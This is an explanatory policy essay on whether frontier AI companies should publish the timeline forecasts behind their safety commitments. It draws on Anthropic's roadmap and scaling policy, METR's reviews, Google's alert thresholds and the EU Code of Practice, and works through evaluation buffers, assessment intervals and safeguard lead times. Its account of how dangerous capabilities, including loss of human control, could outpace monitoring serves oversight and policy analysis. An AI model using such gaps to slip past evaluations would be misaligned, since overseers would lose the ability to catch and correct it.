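# Should AI Companies Publish the Timelines Behind Their Safety Commitments?

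## What a timeline assumption is and why its publication is disputed

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable or nearly the most capable AI models, publish plans for keeping those models safe. In these plans, they often promise to have a certain protection ready by the time a model can do a certain dangerous thing. How good such a promise is depends partly on when the company expects a model to gain that ability. The company's timeline assumption is the date, range or probability distribution it uses for this. Companies often keep this assumption private, and they disagree with some of their critics about whether they should.

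Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with deadlines. One goal, due July 1, 2027, is a broad security upgrade to protect the company's internal systems against anyone trying to steal its models or tamper with their training. In the same document, as revised on October 19, 2026, Anthropic says it is plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its AI systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers, including AI researchers. The company expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the examples it lists do not include the security upgrade.

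Readers can't tell whether July 2027 is soon enough. "As soon as early 2027" is the earliest date Anthropic thinks possible, but the company doesn't indicate how likely that date is. The word "plausible" could describe a 5% or a 50% chance that automated research arrives before July 2027. If Anthropic thinks the chance is 5% and 2029 is the most likely year, the deadline leaves a comfortable margin, but if it thinks the chance is 50%, the upgrade has an even chance of coming too late.

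Three weeks later, on November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the automated-research threshold in its safety policy "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had seen much of the private evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It listed forecasts of future models' scores among the things it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. So the forecasts exist, but outsiders cannot see them, even though a safety decision now rests on expectations of this kind.

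Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security could keep up. The pause gives the company more time to guard against misuse by customers. But automated research happens inside the company, with models that the public may never receive, so a pause on releases does not by itself change when that research arrives.

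### What a safety promise consists of

A safety framework is a lab's document stating which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary one. Its core is a table that pairs defined levels of ability, called capability thresholds, with the protections each level calls for.

Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met under either of two conditions. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that it observes or expects AI progress at double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate is a demanding standard. If computing power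 and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed must deliver two years of such gains, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The word "expects" lets the company act before the evidence is complete, which is useful because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But it also makes the trigger depend on a forecast. Informed people disagree even about how much acceleration has already happened. Anthropic's public risk report in August put it below a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that one set of figures implied 1.97, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by July, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against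 that view. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read the public findings in November and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it. Since people disagree this much about existing data, they are unlikely to agree about a forecast they haven't seen.

Frameworks also vary in how binding they are. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* distinguishes the measures Anthropic commits to regardless of what its competitors do from the more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. Roadmap goals are even less binding. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade itself. A company can miss such a deadline without breaking a promise, and whether a four-month delay matters depends almost entirely on how far off the danger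 is.

In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for a study of extreme security measures from May 15 to September 30, because it wanted the people and resources for its broader security upgrade. Anyone can trace the change in Anthropic's public archive of its earlier goals. The delay was a decision about the safety budget, meaning the money, staff and computing power that a company assigns to safety work. In the same update, the company doubted that it could move to isolated networks within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed." The lead time for this safeguard, meaning the time needed to build it and put it into operation, looked longer than the time left before powerful AI might be developed.

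### Four dates that a company can hold at once

People who argue about a company's "timelines" often mean different things by the word. A forecast is a belief about when something will happen. A target is a date by which the company intends to make something happen. A planning assumption is the date that staff work to when they schedule safeguards, and a careful company may set it earlier than it expects the event to happen, to leave a margin for error. A chief executive's comment in an interview could be any of these, or a personal hunch, or partly a message to investors and recruits.

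Suppose that in December 2026 an invented company, Northgate, asks when its models will be able to do the work of its research staff. Its forecasters give a 10% chance by March 2028 and a 50% chance by June 2029. Management has set a target of December 2028 for building such a system. The security team would rather be early than late, so it plans for March 2028. The chief executive tells a podcast that it will probably happen by the end of next year. Nobody at Northgate is lying, and yet a security upgrade with a lead time of 18 months has four different latest starting dates:

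| Kind of date | Northgate's date | Latest start for the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Executive's remark | December 2027 | June 2026 |
| Planning assumption | March 2028 | September 2026 |
| Target | December 2028 | June 2027 |
| Forecast (even odds) | June 2029 | December 2027 |

If Northgate has not started work on the upgrade, it is six months late by its chief executive's date and three months late by its security team's, but it has a year to spare by the forecasters' middle estimate.

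Outsiders would learn little from one of these dates unless Northgate also said which kind it was. Publishing two could be awkward, because the forecasters give management less than even odds of hitting its own target, and a company may have ordinary business reasons to keep that from its investors. The probabilities also show how much risk a plan accepts. On Northgate's numbers, the chance that safeguards arrive after the capability is one in ten if they are ready in March 2028 and one in two if they are ready in June 2029.

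Critics sometimes confuse the date an executive predicts with the date a company plans around. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses labs' safety efforts, noted that Anthropic had no plan to reach the security needed for artificial general intelligence by 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that such AI, which would roughly match people at most kinds of mental work, would arrive by then. Stein-Perlman's point was fair to raise, but he was comparing a plan with an executive's remark, and Anthropic could have answered that its security staff worked to a different date. Without a published planning assumption, nobody outside the company could have checked that answer.

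In Anthropic's current documents, July 1, 2027 is a target. "As soon as early 2027" is best read as a planning assumption, since it marks when the company wants to be ready rather than when it thinks the capability will most likely arrive. The forecasts themselves are still not public.

### Who would see the assumption, and how much of it

Companies already show different things to different people, so the choice is not only between telling everyone and telling no one. Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the board. METR read a private version of the August risk report. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's.

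The principle behind such arrangements has precedents. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. The companies were still to share any information they could not publish with "trusted actors," including their home governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, outlines a three-tiered scheme of this sort for one narrow field in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

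Each audience can use a date differently. A board can change the budget, an auditor can compare the date with internal schedules and spending, and a regulator can compare it with other companies' dates. The general public can do none of this directly, but it includes the biosecurity experts, legislators and independent researchers who would have to prepare for the capability, as well as every rival lab.

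What the company discloses matters as much as who receives it. A bare date reveals little and is easy to misread, as Northgate's four dates show. A probability distribution lets a reader see how cautious the plan is. To judge whether the date is any good, an expert would need the reasoning behind the distribution, such as score trends for unreleased models and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. Unfortunately, that reasoning is also what a competitor would most like to read. METR faced this trade-off. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal," as Brinsa (2026) quotes the evaluators in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

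### How the proposal arose, and the replies to it

Early calls for openness concerned what models can do now. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a post about the work of ARC Evals (later METR), argued that sharing this information significantly improves society's ability to handle the risks, but granted that the issue was "certainly not straightforward." In October 2024, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a joint proposal, although they had disagreed over SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, they proposed that a lab inform the public when it first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan. The US government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement to keep the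 lab anonymous. The public would learn that a capability had arrived but would get no advance warning.

In an online forum discussion of what AI companies should do, one participant suggested publishing capability forecasts, which predict when models will have particular abilities. Another mostly agreed but said that some forms of transparency have serious drawbacks, and that a lab which knows it is responsible may reasonably decide against them. This participant argued that the more responsible a lab seems, the more sympathy it deserves when it says it thought hard and chose not to disclose. The first participant replied that no existing lab had earned that much trust, and that a leaked forecast would do far less damage than a leaked algorithm. In the first participant's view, the main drawback of publishing forecasts was that governments might regulate the industry once they understood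 what it expects. A third participant saw other drawbacks, including bad publicity and the possibility that an alarmed government would merge the labs into a national program to speed up AI development.

The appeal to trust is somewhat circular, because a large part of being "responsible" here is keeping safeguards on schedule, and outsiders need the dates to check that.

Transformer later made the case for publication to a wider audience. It asked companies for forecasts and more detailed projections of risk over the coming months and years, so that outsiders could warn the public if preparations lagged. Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, worried in the article that if high risks arrived within a few years, companies would probably break their safety policies, at least in spirit, because they lacked time to prepare. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and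 Strategy, complained that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework." *Total research transparency would be nice*, written after a long effort to inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI, makes the broadest version of the argument. According to the post, outside evaluators now have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish, a burden that full openness would reverse.

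The companies' main objection is commercial and competitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made it harder for outsiders to check METR's work. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying the missing details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up. Anthropic does favor mandatory disclosure of other information. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), it proposed requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, and its later proposal added a risk report at least every six months. The 2025 proposal would not require developers to publish expected dates.

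McCandlish's point is a strong argument against releasing the evidence behind a forecast, but a much weaker one against releasing the forecast itself. "As soon as early 2027" has been public for some time, and nobody has learned how to train a model from it. People would learn no more about that from "30% by mid-2027". Publishing a near date could still do harm if rivals took it as a reason to hurry.

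Publication could also distort the forecasts themselves. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary, reports that METR has acknowledged that disclosure might encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. Similarly, a company that must publish its forecasts could stop making them, or could keep a bland one for the public and a franker one for its security team. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk, which makes it harder for those that sign it to have no forecast but does less to stop them from keeping separate public and private ones.

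## How an expected date shapes a safety plan

A company that keeps a franker forecast for its security team has a practical reason, since the team has to decide when to start building things. The forecast also affects how early a warning has to come and how many people the work needs. One kind of threshold is defined partly by a rate of progress. The calculations are short enough to do by hand, but outsiders usually lack the numbers.

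### When to start building

Suppose a lab's forecasters give a dangerous capability a 10% chance of arriving within 6 months, a 50% chance within 15 months and a 90% chance within 36 months. The safeguard against it takes 12 months to build, and work starts today. A manager who looks only at the 15-month estimate would think the lab has three months to spare.

The capability could still arrive before month 12. The forecast probability rises from 10% at month 6 to 50% at month 15. If it rises evenly, it gains about 27 percentage points by month 12, so the chance that the capability arrives before then is about 37%. An even rise is a crude assumption, but a lognormal distribution (a smooth curve with a long tail of late dates) fitted to the same three points gives nearly the same answer.

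| Safeguard ready in | Work has to start | Chance the capability comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Six months ago | 10% |
| Month 9 | Three months ago | 23% |
| Month 12 | Today | 37% |
| Month 15 | In three months | 50% |
| Month 18 | In six months | 56% |

A lab that would accept only a one-in-ten chance of being late should have started six months ago. Delay adds the most risk early on, with each lost month adding more than four percentage points between months 6 and 15 and about two after that.

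Suppose a second lab has the same middle estimate and the same 12-month project, but its forecasters put the 10% mark at month 12 instead of month 6. Its risk of finishing the project too late is 10%, compared with 37% for the first lab. If both labs published only the middle estimate, they would look equally careful.

The time needed to build a safeguard is also uncertain. Anthropic finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, though it had begun with only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. Other projects overrun, and if the 12-month safeguard takes 18 months, the risk rises from 37% to 56% without any change in the forecast. So a reader who wanted to check the plan would need the company's estimate of how long the safeguard will take to build, as well as its expected date.

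### How early a warning has to come

Labs also test their models for dangerous abilities, and a test can correct a bad forecast. But labs run tests only at intervals, and a model can improve a good deal between tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the plan that covers Google DeepMind's models, defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold a little below each one, to catch a model that might cross the critical level before the next full assessment.

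When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually centers on applying safeguards. If the model still looks far from the critical level and its risks look acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead.

The distance between the two levels is the safety buffer. For the alert to work, the buffer must be at least as large as the progress a model can make between assessments:

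buffer ≥ rate of progress × assessment interval

If a lab's models gain 5 points a month on its scale and it tests them every six months, it needs a 30-point buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, that buffer lasts only three months. A model just under the alert threshold at one test could then pass the critical level three months later and stay above it undetected for another three, ending up 30 points past it by the next test.

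A gradual speed-up causes the same trouble a little later. If the rate climbs steadily from 5 to 10 points a month over the six months, the buffer runs out after about four and a half. The lab therefore has to size its buffer for the progress it expects over the coming interval, which is a forecast, and past test scores give only part of the answer. Progress may well go on speeding up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that METR had found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

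Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if, given the rate of progress, the buffer no longer seems adequate. But it doesn't publish the size of any buffer, the rate of progress it assumes or a fixed interval between assessments. It fully assesses each new frontier model before the first outside release, and repeats the assessment for later versions whose abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. The time between assessments therefore depends partly on Google's release schedule, which outsiders can't see in advance.

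The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that, until October 2024, the company's testing method included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic replaced the figure with informal estimates of how further research would change its models' abilities, because the science was too immature for anyone to say precisely how large a buffer should be. At the same time, it lengthened the maximum gap between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter gap had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing better.

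The old figure still helps show the effect of a change of pace. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months (ln 6 ÷ ln 9 = 0.82 of a year), which is longer than a six-month interval. At double that pace, 81-fold a year, the buffer lasts just under five months, so the six-month interval is too long.

A lab can avoid some of this by setting the interval between assessments by AI progress instead of months. The October 2024 policy also called for a new assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A sixfold buffer covers fourfold growth however quickly it happens, so by this measure the lab doesn't need a forecast to notice the danger in time.

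Noticing is not the same as being ready, though. If a lab starts building a safeguard only when a test sets off the alert, the buffer has to cover the building time as well:

buffer ≥ rate of progress × (assessment interval + lead time)

If the lab in the example tests every six months and takes 12 months to build a safeguard, it needs a buffer of 90 points at the old pace and 180 at the new one, compared with 30 and 60 under the simpler rule. Google describes its alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than its critical levels. That sounds like a buffer for detecting a capability, and it would be a small one if the safeguard took a year to build.

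### Thresholds that are themselves rates

Anthropic's test for accelerated AI research is whether the rate of progress has doubled, so the result depends on the baseline, the ordinary rate the company uses for comparison.

Progress must be double each of two baselines. The first is the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The second is the rate the company would expect today without AI's contributions. Anthropic can calculate the first from its records, but nobody can observe the second because it describes research today without much AI help.

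The choice of comparison period can decide whether a threshold is met. Suppose a company's models gained 8 points a year on some index during a slow period and 12 during a fast one, and now gain 20. Progress is now 2.5 times the slow rate and about 1.7 times the fast one. Anthropic's rule uses the fast period, so the threshold would not be met, but a reader without the yearly scores couldn't tell which period the company had used.

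The real figures are about as sensitive. METR's main analysis found that scores on Anthropic's internal index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to Brinsa, other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa adds that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it was. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained period, which may not be the one METR used, March 2024 to October 2025.

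Anthropic has also had trouble settling the definition, revising the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Since July, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic argues that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of self-reinforcing acceleration. The company admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize." Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any frontier lab to modify or avoid applying a threshold that a model has technically crossed if the crossing seems harmless. He also expects labs to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold when it technically hasn't. Either would be hard for outsiders to detect without the baseline.

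In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The day before, its published safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research. But better tests of the released model would not help anyone check what Anthropic told investors.

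Reports from staff are a poor substitute for the baseline. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that AI made them about 12 times faster, which sounds like far more than a doubling. Cotra explains why the two figures may describe the same situation. If computing power keeps tripling each year, as in Anthropic's example, 81-fold progress in a year requires a 27-fold gain in efficiency, which is three years' worth at the ordinary pace. Cotra's own estimate is similar, at 2.5 to 3 times the usual pace.

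Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. In the very simple model Cotra uses, labor and computing power matter equally and output grows with the square root of labor, so tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times the labor. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she roughly estimates that it would take ten times the labor. She says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

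Google has a comparable threshold, which a model reaches once people have used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates." Google doesn't say how much counts as substantial or which years count as historical. Its wording also refers to an acceleration that has already happened, while Anthropic can act on one it expects.

Publishing the baseline would let readers check which periods Anthropic had compared, but it wouldn't end the argument. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Readers also lacked some of the evidence before the November redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 risk report, notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public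 evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

A doubling in the pace of AI progress would also disrupt starting dates. Suppose the forecasters at the lab with a 12-month safeguard had not allowed for any acceleration. If progress toward the capability is twice as fast, their 6, 15 and 36 months become 3, 7.5 and 18, and the chance that the capability arrives before the safeguard rises from 37% to 67%. If AI also halves the time needed to build the safeguard, the chance drops back to 37%. Halving the build time may be realistic for software such as automated testing, but it is less so for a security upgrade that depends on new buildings, hardware deliveries or background checks.

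### What a date does to a budget

The earlier the expected date, the more people a lab needs to finish the same work in time. A safeguard that needs 60 person-years takes 20 people if the lab has 36 months, 48 if it has 15, and 120 if it has six. These figures understate the staff needed on short schedules because, as Cotra remarks in another context, ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done as one. Past a certain point, a lab can't make up for a late start by adding people.

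Dates also help safety staff compete for resources inside a company. Anthropic says its roadmap goals should act as a "forcing function" for work that is otherwise hard to prioritize and can conflict with immediate commercial aims. A manager who believes the danger is five years away can easily postpone such work until next quarter.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade. It set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

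The words "to date" fixed the amount at its July 2023 level, so its share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company bought more. If the total doubled every year, the 20% would fall to 10% after one year and just over 1% after four. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the computing power over the four years. It could have kept its promise by dividing the amount evenly or by saving most of it for the last year, though saving it would make sense only if the company was confident that superintelligence would not arrive early.

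The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and said it would integrate the work into its wider research. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to the promised 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had given the public a deadline, a budget and a rough idea of when the danger might come, which is more than most labs have offered. But it did not publish yearly amounts or a record of what the team received, so outsiders could not see a shortfall until people left.

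### Whether a capability trigger makes dates unnecessary

Safety frameworks are meant to work without predictions. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the core idea as "evaluation-gated scaling", in which a company uses test results to determine when it has to add protections or stop. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a capability comes in 2027 or 2035, and publishing a date only gives people something to argue about.

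For some risks this is right. If the danger comes from customers misusing a model, the lab can test the model before release and hold it back until the filters work. If a safeguard takes a week to switch on, a few weeks' warning is plenty.

Waiting for the alert stops working when a safeguard takes longer to prepare than the warning lasts. If the alert threshold is 30 points below the critical level and progress is 5 points a month, a lab gets at most six months of warning. It may get none if the model passes the threshold just after a test. A 12-month safeguard started at the alert will therefore be at least six months late, or at least nine months late if progress is 10 points a month. The lab can avoid this only by starting before the alert, and it needs an expected date to know how early to start.

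Google's framework allows the company to wait until a model reaches the level in question before choosing specific safeguards, because it can't always anticipate which ones a future model will need. Waiting is sensible where the best defense depends on the threat at the time, but a lab can't order equipment for a security measure until it has chosen the measure.

Pistillo proposes replacing today's thresholds with precursory capabilities, the simpler abilities a model would need before it could do something dangerous. This would give labs earlier warning. If a precursor usually appears 60 points before the critical level, a lab has a year's notice when capability rises 5 points a month, but only six months when it rises 10. The lab therefore still has to estimate the rate to know whether the notice is long enough.

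A defender of triggers could answer that the lab should stop until the safeguard is ready. GovAI recounts that Anthropic promised this in its first policy, committing to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Under such a promise, the 37% in the earlier example is largely the chance of an expensive pause, and the company bears much of the cost of its own bad forecast.

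But a pause that begins after training may come too late for some dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that once a trained model exists, someone can steal it, even if the company stops all further training and use. METR therefore recommended that labs try to forecast the abilities of future models, and avoid developing any that their protections can't safely handle. A lab can follow that advice only if it estimates, before training starts, what the next model will be able to do and whether the lab's security will be ready.

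Anthropic has also given up the unconditional promise. Since February 2026 it has argued that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the world could become less safe. It still commits to delay in certain situations. One is when it has developed, or "will imminently develop", a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. To apply that rule, Anthropic needs an expected date for its own models to cross the threshold and another for its competitors' models.

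## What European and American law requires companies to disclose

Anthropic must also give European regulators an estimate of when its models will reach a higher level of risk. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which roughly means large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights, but it doesn't specify how. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, fills in the details for companies that choose to sign it, as Anthropic has. The code's Safety and Security chapter requires each signatory to provide this estimate. California requires companies to publish more of their safety plans than the EU does, and New York soon will, but neither state requires such an estimate.

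### What companies have to estimate

Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Code requires a company's safety framework to include, for each systemic risk with defined tiers, an estimate of when the company reasonably foresees having a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models. A risk tier is the Code's version of a capability threshold, a measurable level set mainly by what a model can do.

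Companies define their own tiers, but they must use tiers for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. For any other systemic risk, a company may use a different test of what is acceptable if tiers don't suit, and then it owes no estimate. A complete framework should therefore contain at least four estimates. A company can't avoid giving one by passing its top tier, because it must always define at least one tier that its model hasn't reached.

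The estimate is of when the company will have such a model, whether or not it plans to sell the model. On a plain reading, a model that only the company's own researchers use would count, which matters most for automated AI research.

A company only has to estimate when it will reach its next tier, so how much the estimate reveals depends on where the company has set its tiers. Suppose two labs have equally capable models that score 45 on a cyber ability index and gain 2.5 points a month. One lab has tiers at 40, 60 and 80, so it reports that it will reach the next tier in six months. The other has tiers only at 40 and 80, so it reports 14 months. Both labs expect the same progress, but a regulator who compared the dates without comparing the tiers would think the second lab had more than twice as long to prepare.

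An estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and the wording seems to allow a single date too. A regulator would learn little from a bare range such as "six months to three years", because it gives no probabilities. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to justify each estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties. If a company explains that its range assumes no speed-up from AI research, for example, the regulator can ask about that assumption.

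Companies also have to keep their estimates current. Samwald and colleagues call for "best efforts" to monitor released models for information that bears on the timelines. A company must reassess its whole framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, and each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. After a few years, a regulator could compare the old estimates with the dates when models reached each tier and see which companies forecast well. But a year is a long time between reviews if progress speeds up, and it is largely up to the company to notice this and revise its estimate sooner.

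### What a full answer would look like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, includes a fill-in-the-blank clause on timelines. The company enters its probability of passing its current highest tier within a certain number of months, and the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing it. It then gives its justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. METR wrote the clause out for cyberattacks and told companies to repeat it for every other risk.

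In METR's draft, a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Suppose Northgate, the invented company, has just reached that tier and has set its next one at 64 hours. Its answer might look like this:

| Item in the clause | Northgate's answer |
|---|---|
| Probability within a set period | 37% within 12 months |
| 10th percentile | 6 months |
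| 50th percentile | 15 months |
| 90th percentile | 36 months |
| Justification | Going from 8 hours to 64 takes three doublings, and recent doublings have taken about five months each |
| Assumptions | Computing power keeps growing at its present rate |
| Uncertainties | A doubling could take as little as two months or as much as 12 |

An outsider could use this information to recalculate Northgate's estimates. The middle estimate of 15 months assumes three doublings that take five months each. The early and late estimates, six and 36 months, assume that each doubling takes two months and 12 months respectively. If the regulator's own tests suggested that doublings now took three months, it could tell Northgate that the middle estimate should be nine months.

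The answer also shows how much time Northgate has to build its safeguards. It may have less than it seems, because METR's draft requires protection against most would-be thieves before a company develops a model at the cyber tier. If Northgate needs four months to train such a model, it has to finish the protection four months before the capability arrives.

The template illustrates compliance and is not METR's idea of good practice. A November 2025 revision also draws on California's law and keeps a section on timelines. In it, METR added that it doesn't believe the draft is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The Code doesn't require percentiles either, so a company could submit much less than Northgate and still argue that it had complied.

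### Who gets to see the estimate

The estimates go to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Under Measure 1.4, companies must give the office unredacted access to a framework within five business days of approving it internally. Since a company has to approve its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, the AI Office should have the estimates about a week before launch at the latest. Companies also submit a report on each model. They may remove passages from these reports if national security law requires it, but Measure 1.4 contains no such exception for frameworks.

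The AI Office then has to keep the information confidential. Recital (d), one of the introductory statements that guide how to read the chapter, applies Article 78 of the AI Act to everything companies send. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition by one of the drafting group's vice-chairs, reproduces another chapter's introduction, which says that Article 78 requires recipients to respect confidentiality, particularly of trade secrets and intellectual property, and to protect the information with adequate cybersecurity. These duties fall on the recipient, so Article 78 doesn't stop a company from publishing its own estimate.

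The same recital makes the estimates less binding, because information about future developments and business activities "will be understood as subject to change." This is reasonable, since a company that expected the regulator to hold it to a forecast would be tempted to give a vague one. But it also makes suspicious revisions harder to challenge. Suppose Northgate estimates 15 months in January, then raises the estimate to 30 months in June, just after the AI Office has asked why a safeguard is late. Northgate can point to the recital, and the AI Office would have to challenge the reasons given in the changelog instead of the change itself.

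The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, companies must publish a summary of their framework only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks." They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary if all their models count as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. The public version of a model report must at least describe, in general terms, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The Code sets no such minimum for the summary of a framework, so a company that publishes one, as OpenAI has, can omit the timelines without breaching the Code's wording.

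CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, criticized these limits within weeks of the Code's publication for significantly reducing outside scrutiny of companies' safety practices. But the condition that publication be "necessary" to mitigate risk may be broader than it looks. If biosecurity experts and the people who maintain widely used software need to know roughly when a dangerous ability will arrive in order to prepare, then publishing the date arguably meets that condition. A company could reply that the AI Office already has the date and can warn whoever needs to know, but Article 78 complicates this because the office's warning could not reveal confidential business information. The wording supports either reading, and the company is the first to decide which applies.

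### The discussion of joint forecasts

The Code also lets companies use aggregate forecasts, which combine several companies' views into one estimate. The Signatory Taskforce, in which the companies and the AI Office work out how to apply the Code consistently, discussed such forecasts on March 27, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, gave a presentation, and the companies talked about anonymized joint forecasts.

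At its next meeting, on July 17, the Taskforce discussed copyright, monitoring models after release, and "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). These clauses cover cases where a company considers proceeding because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office told companies to keep them for exceptional circumstances. CADE's account mentions no decision on joint forecasts. The companies may not need a decision, since Measure 1.1 already allows for estimates "produced with other providers." A ruling could still settle whether a joint forecast is enough by itself. The measure currently lets a company take a joint forecast into account, but the estimate must be about the company's own models.

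### Who has signed, and what the AI Office can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the timelines. That chapter applies only to the few providers with the most advanced models, so it has little effect on many of the 21 companies. Meta is not on the list and announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

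Meta still has to obey the AI Act. According to CSET's summary of Article 55, developers of the most advanced models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. None of these duties includes giving an expected date, so only companies that use the Code to show compliance must provide the forecast. A company that shows compliance another way can try to omit it, but may not succeed, because CSET expects the Code to signal how rigorous other approaches should be.

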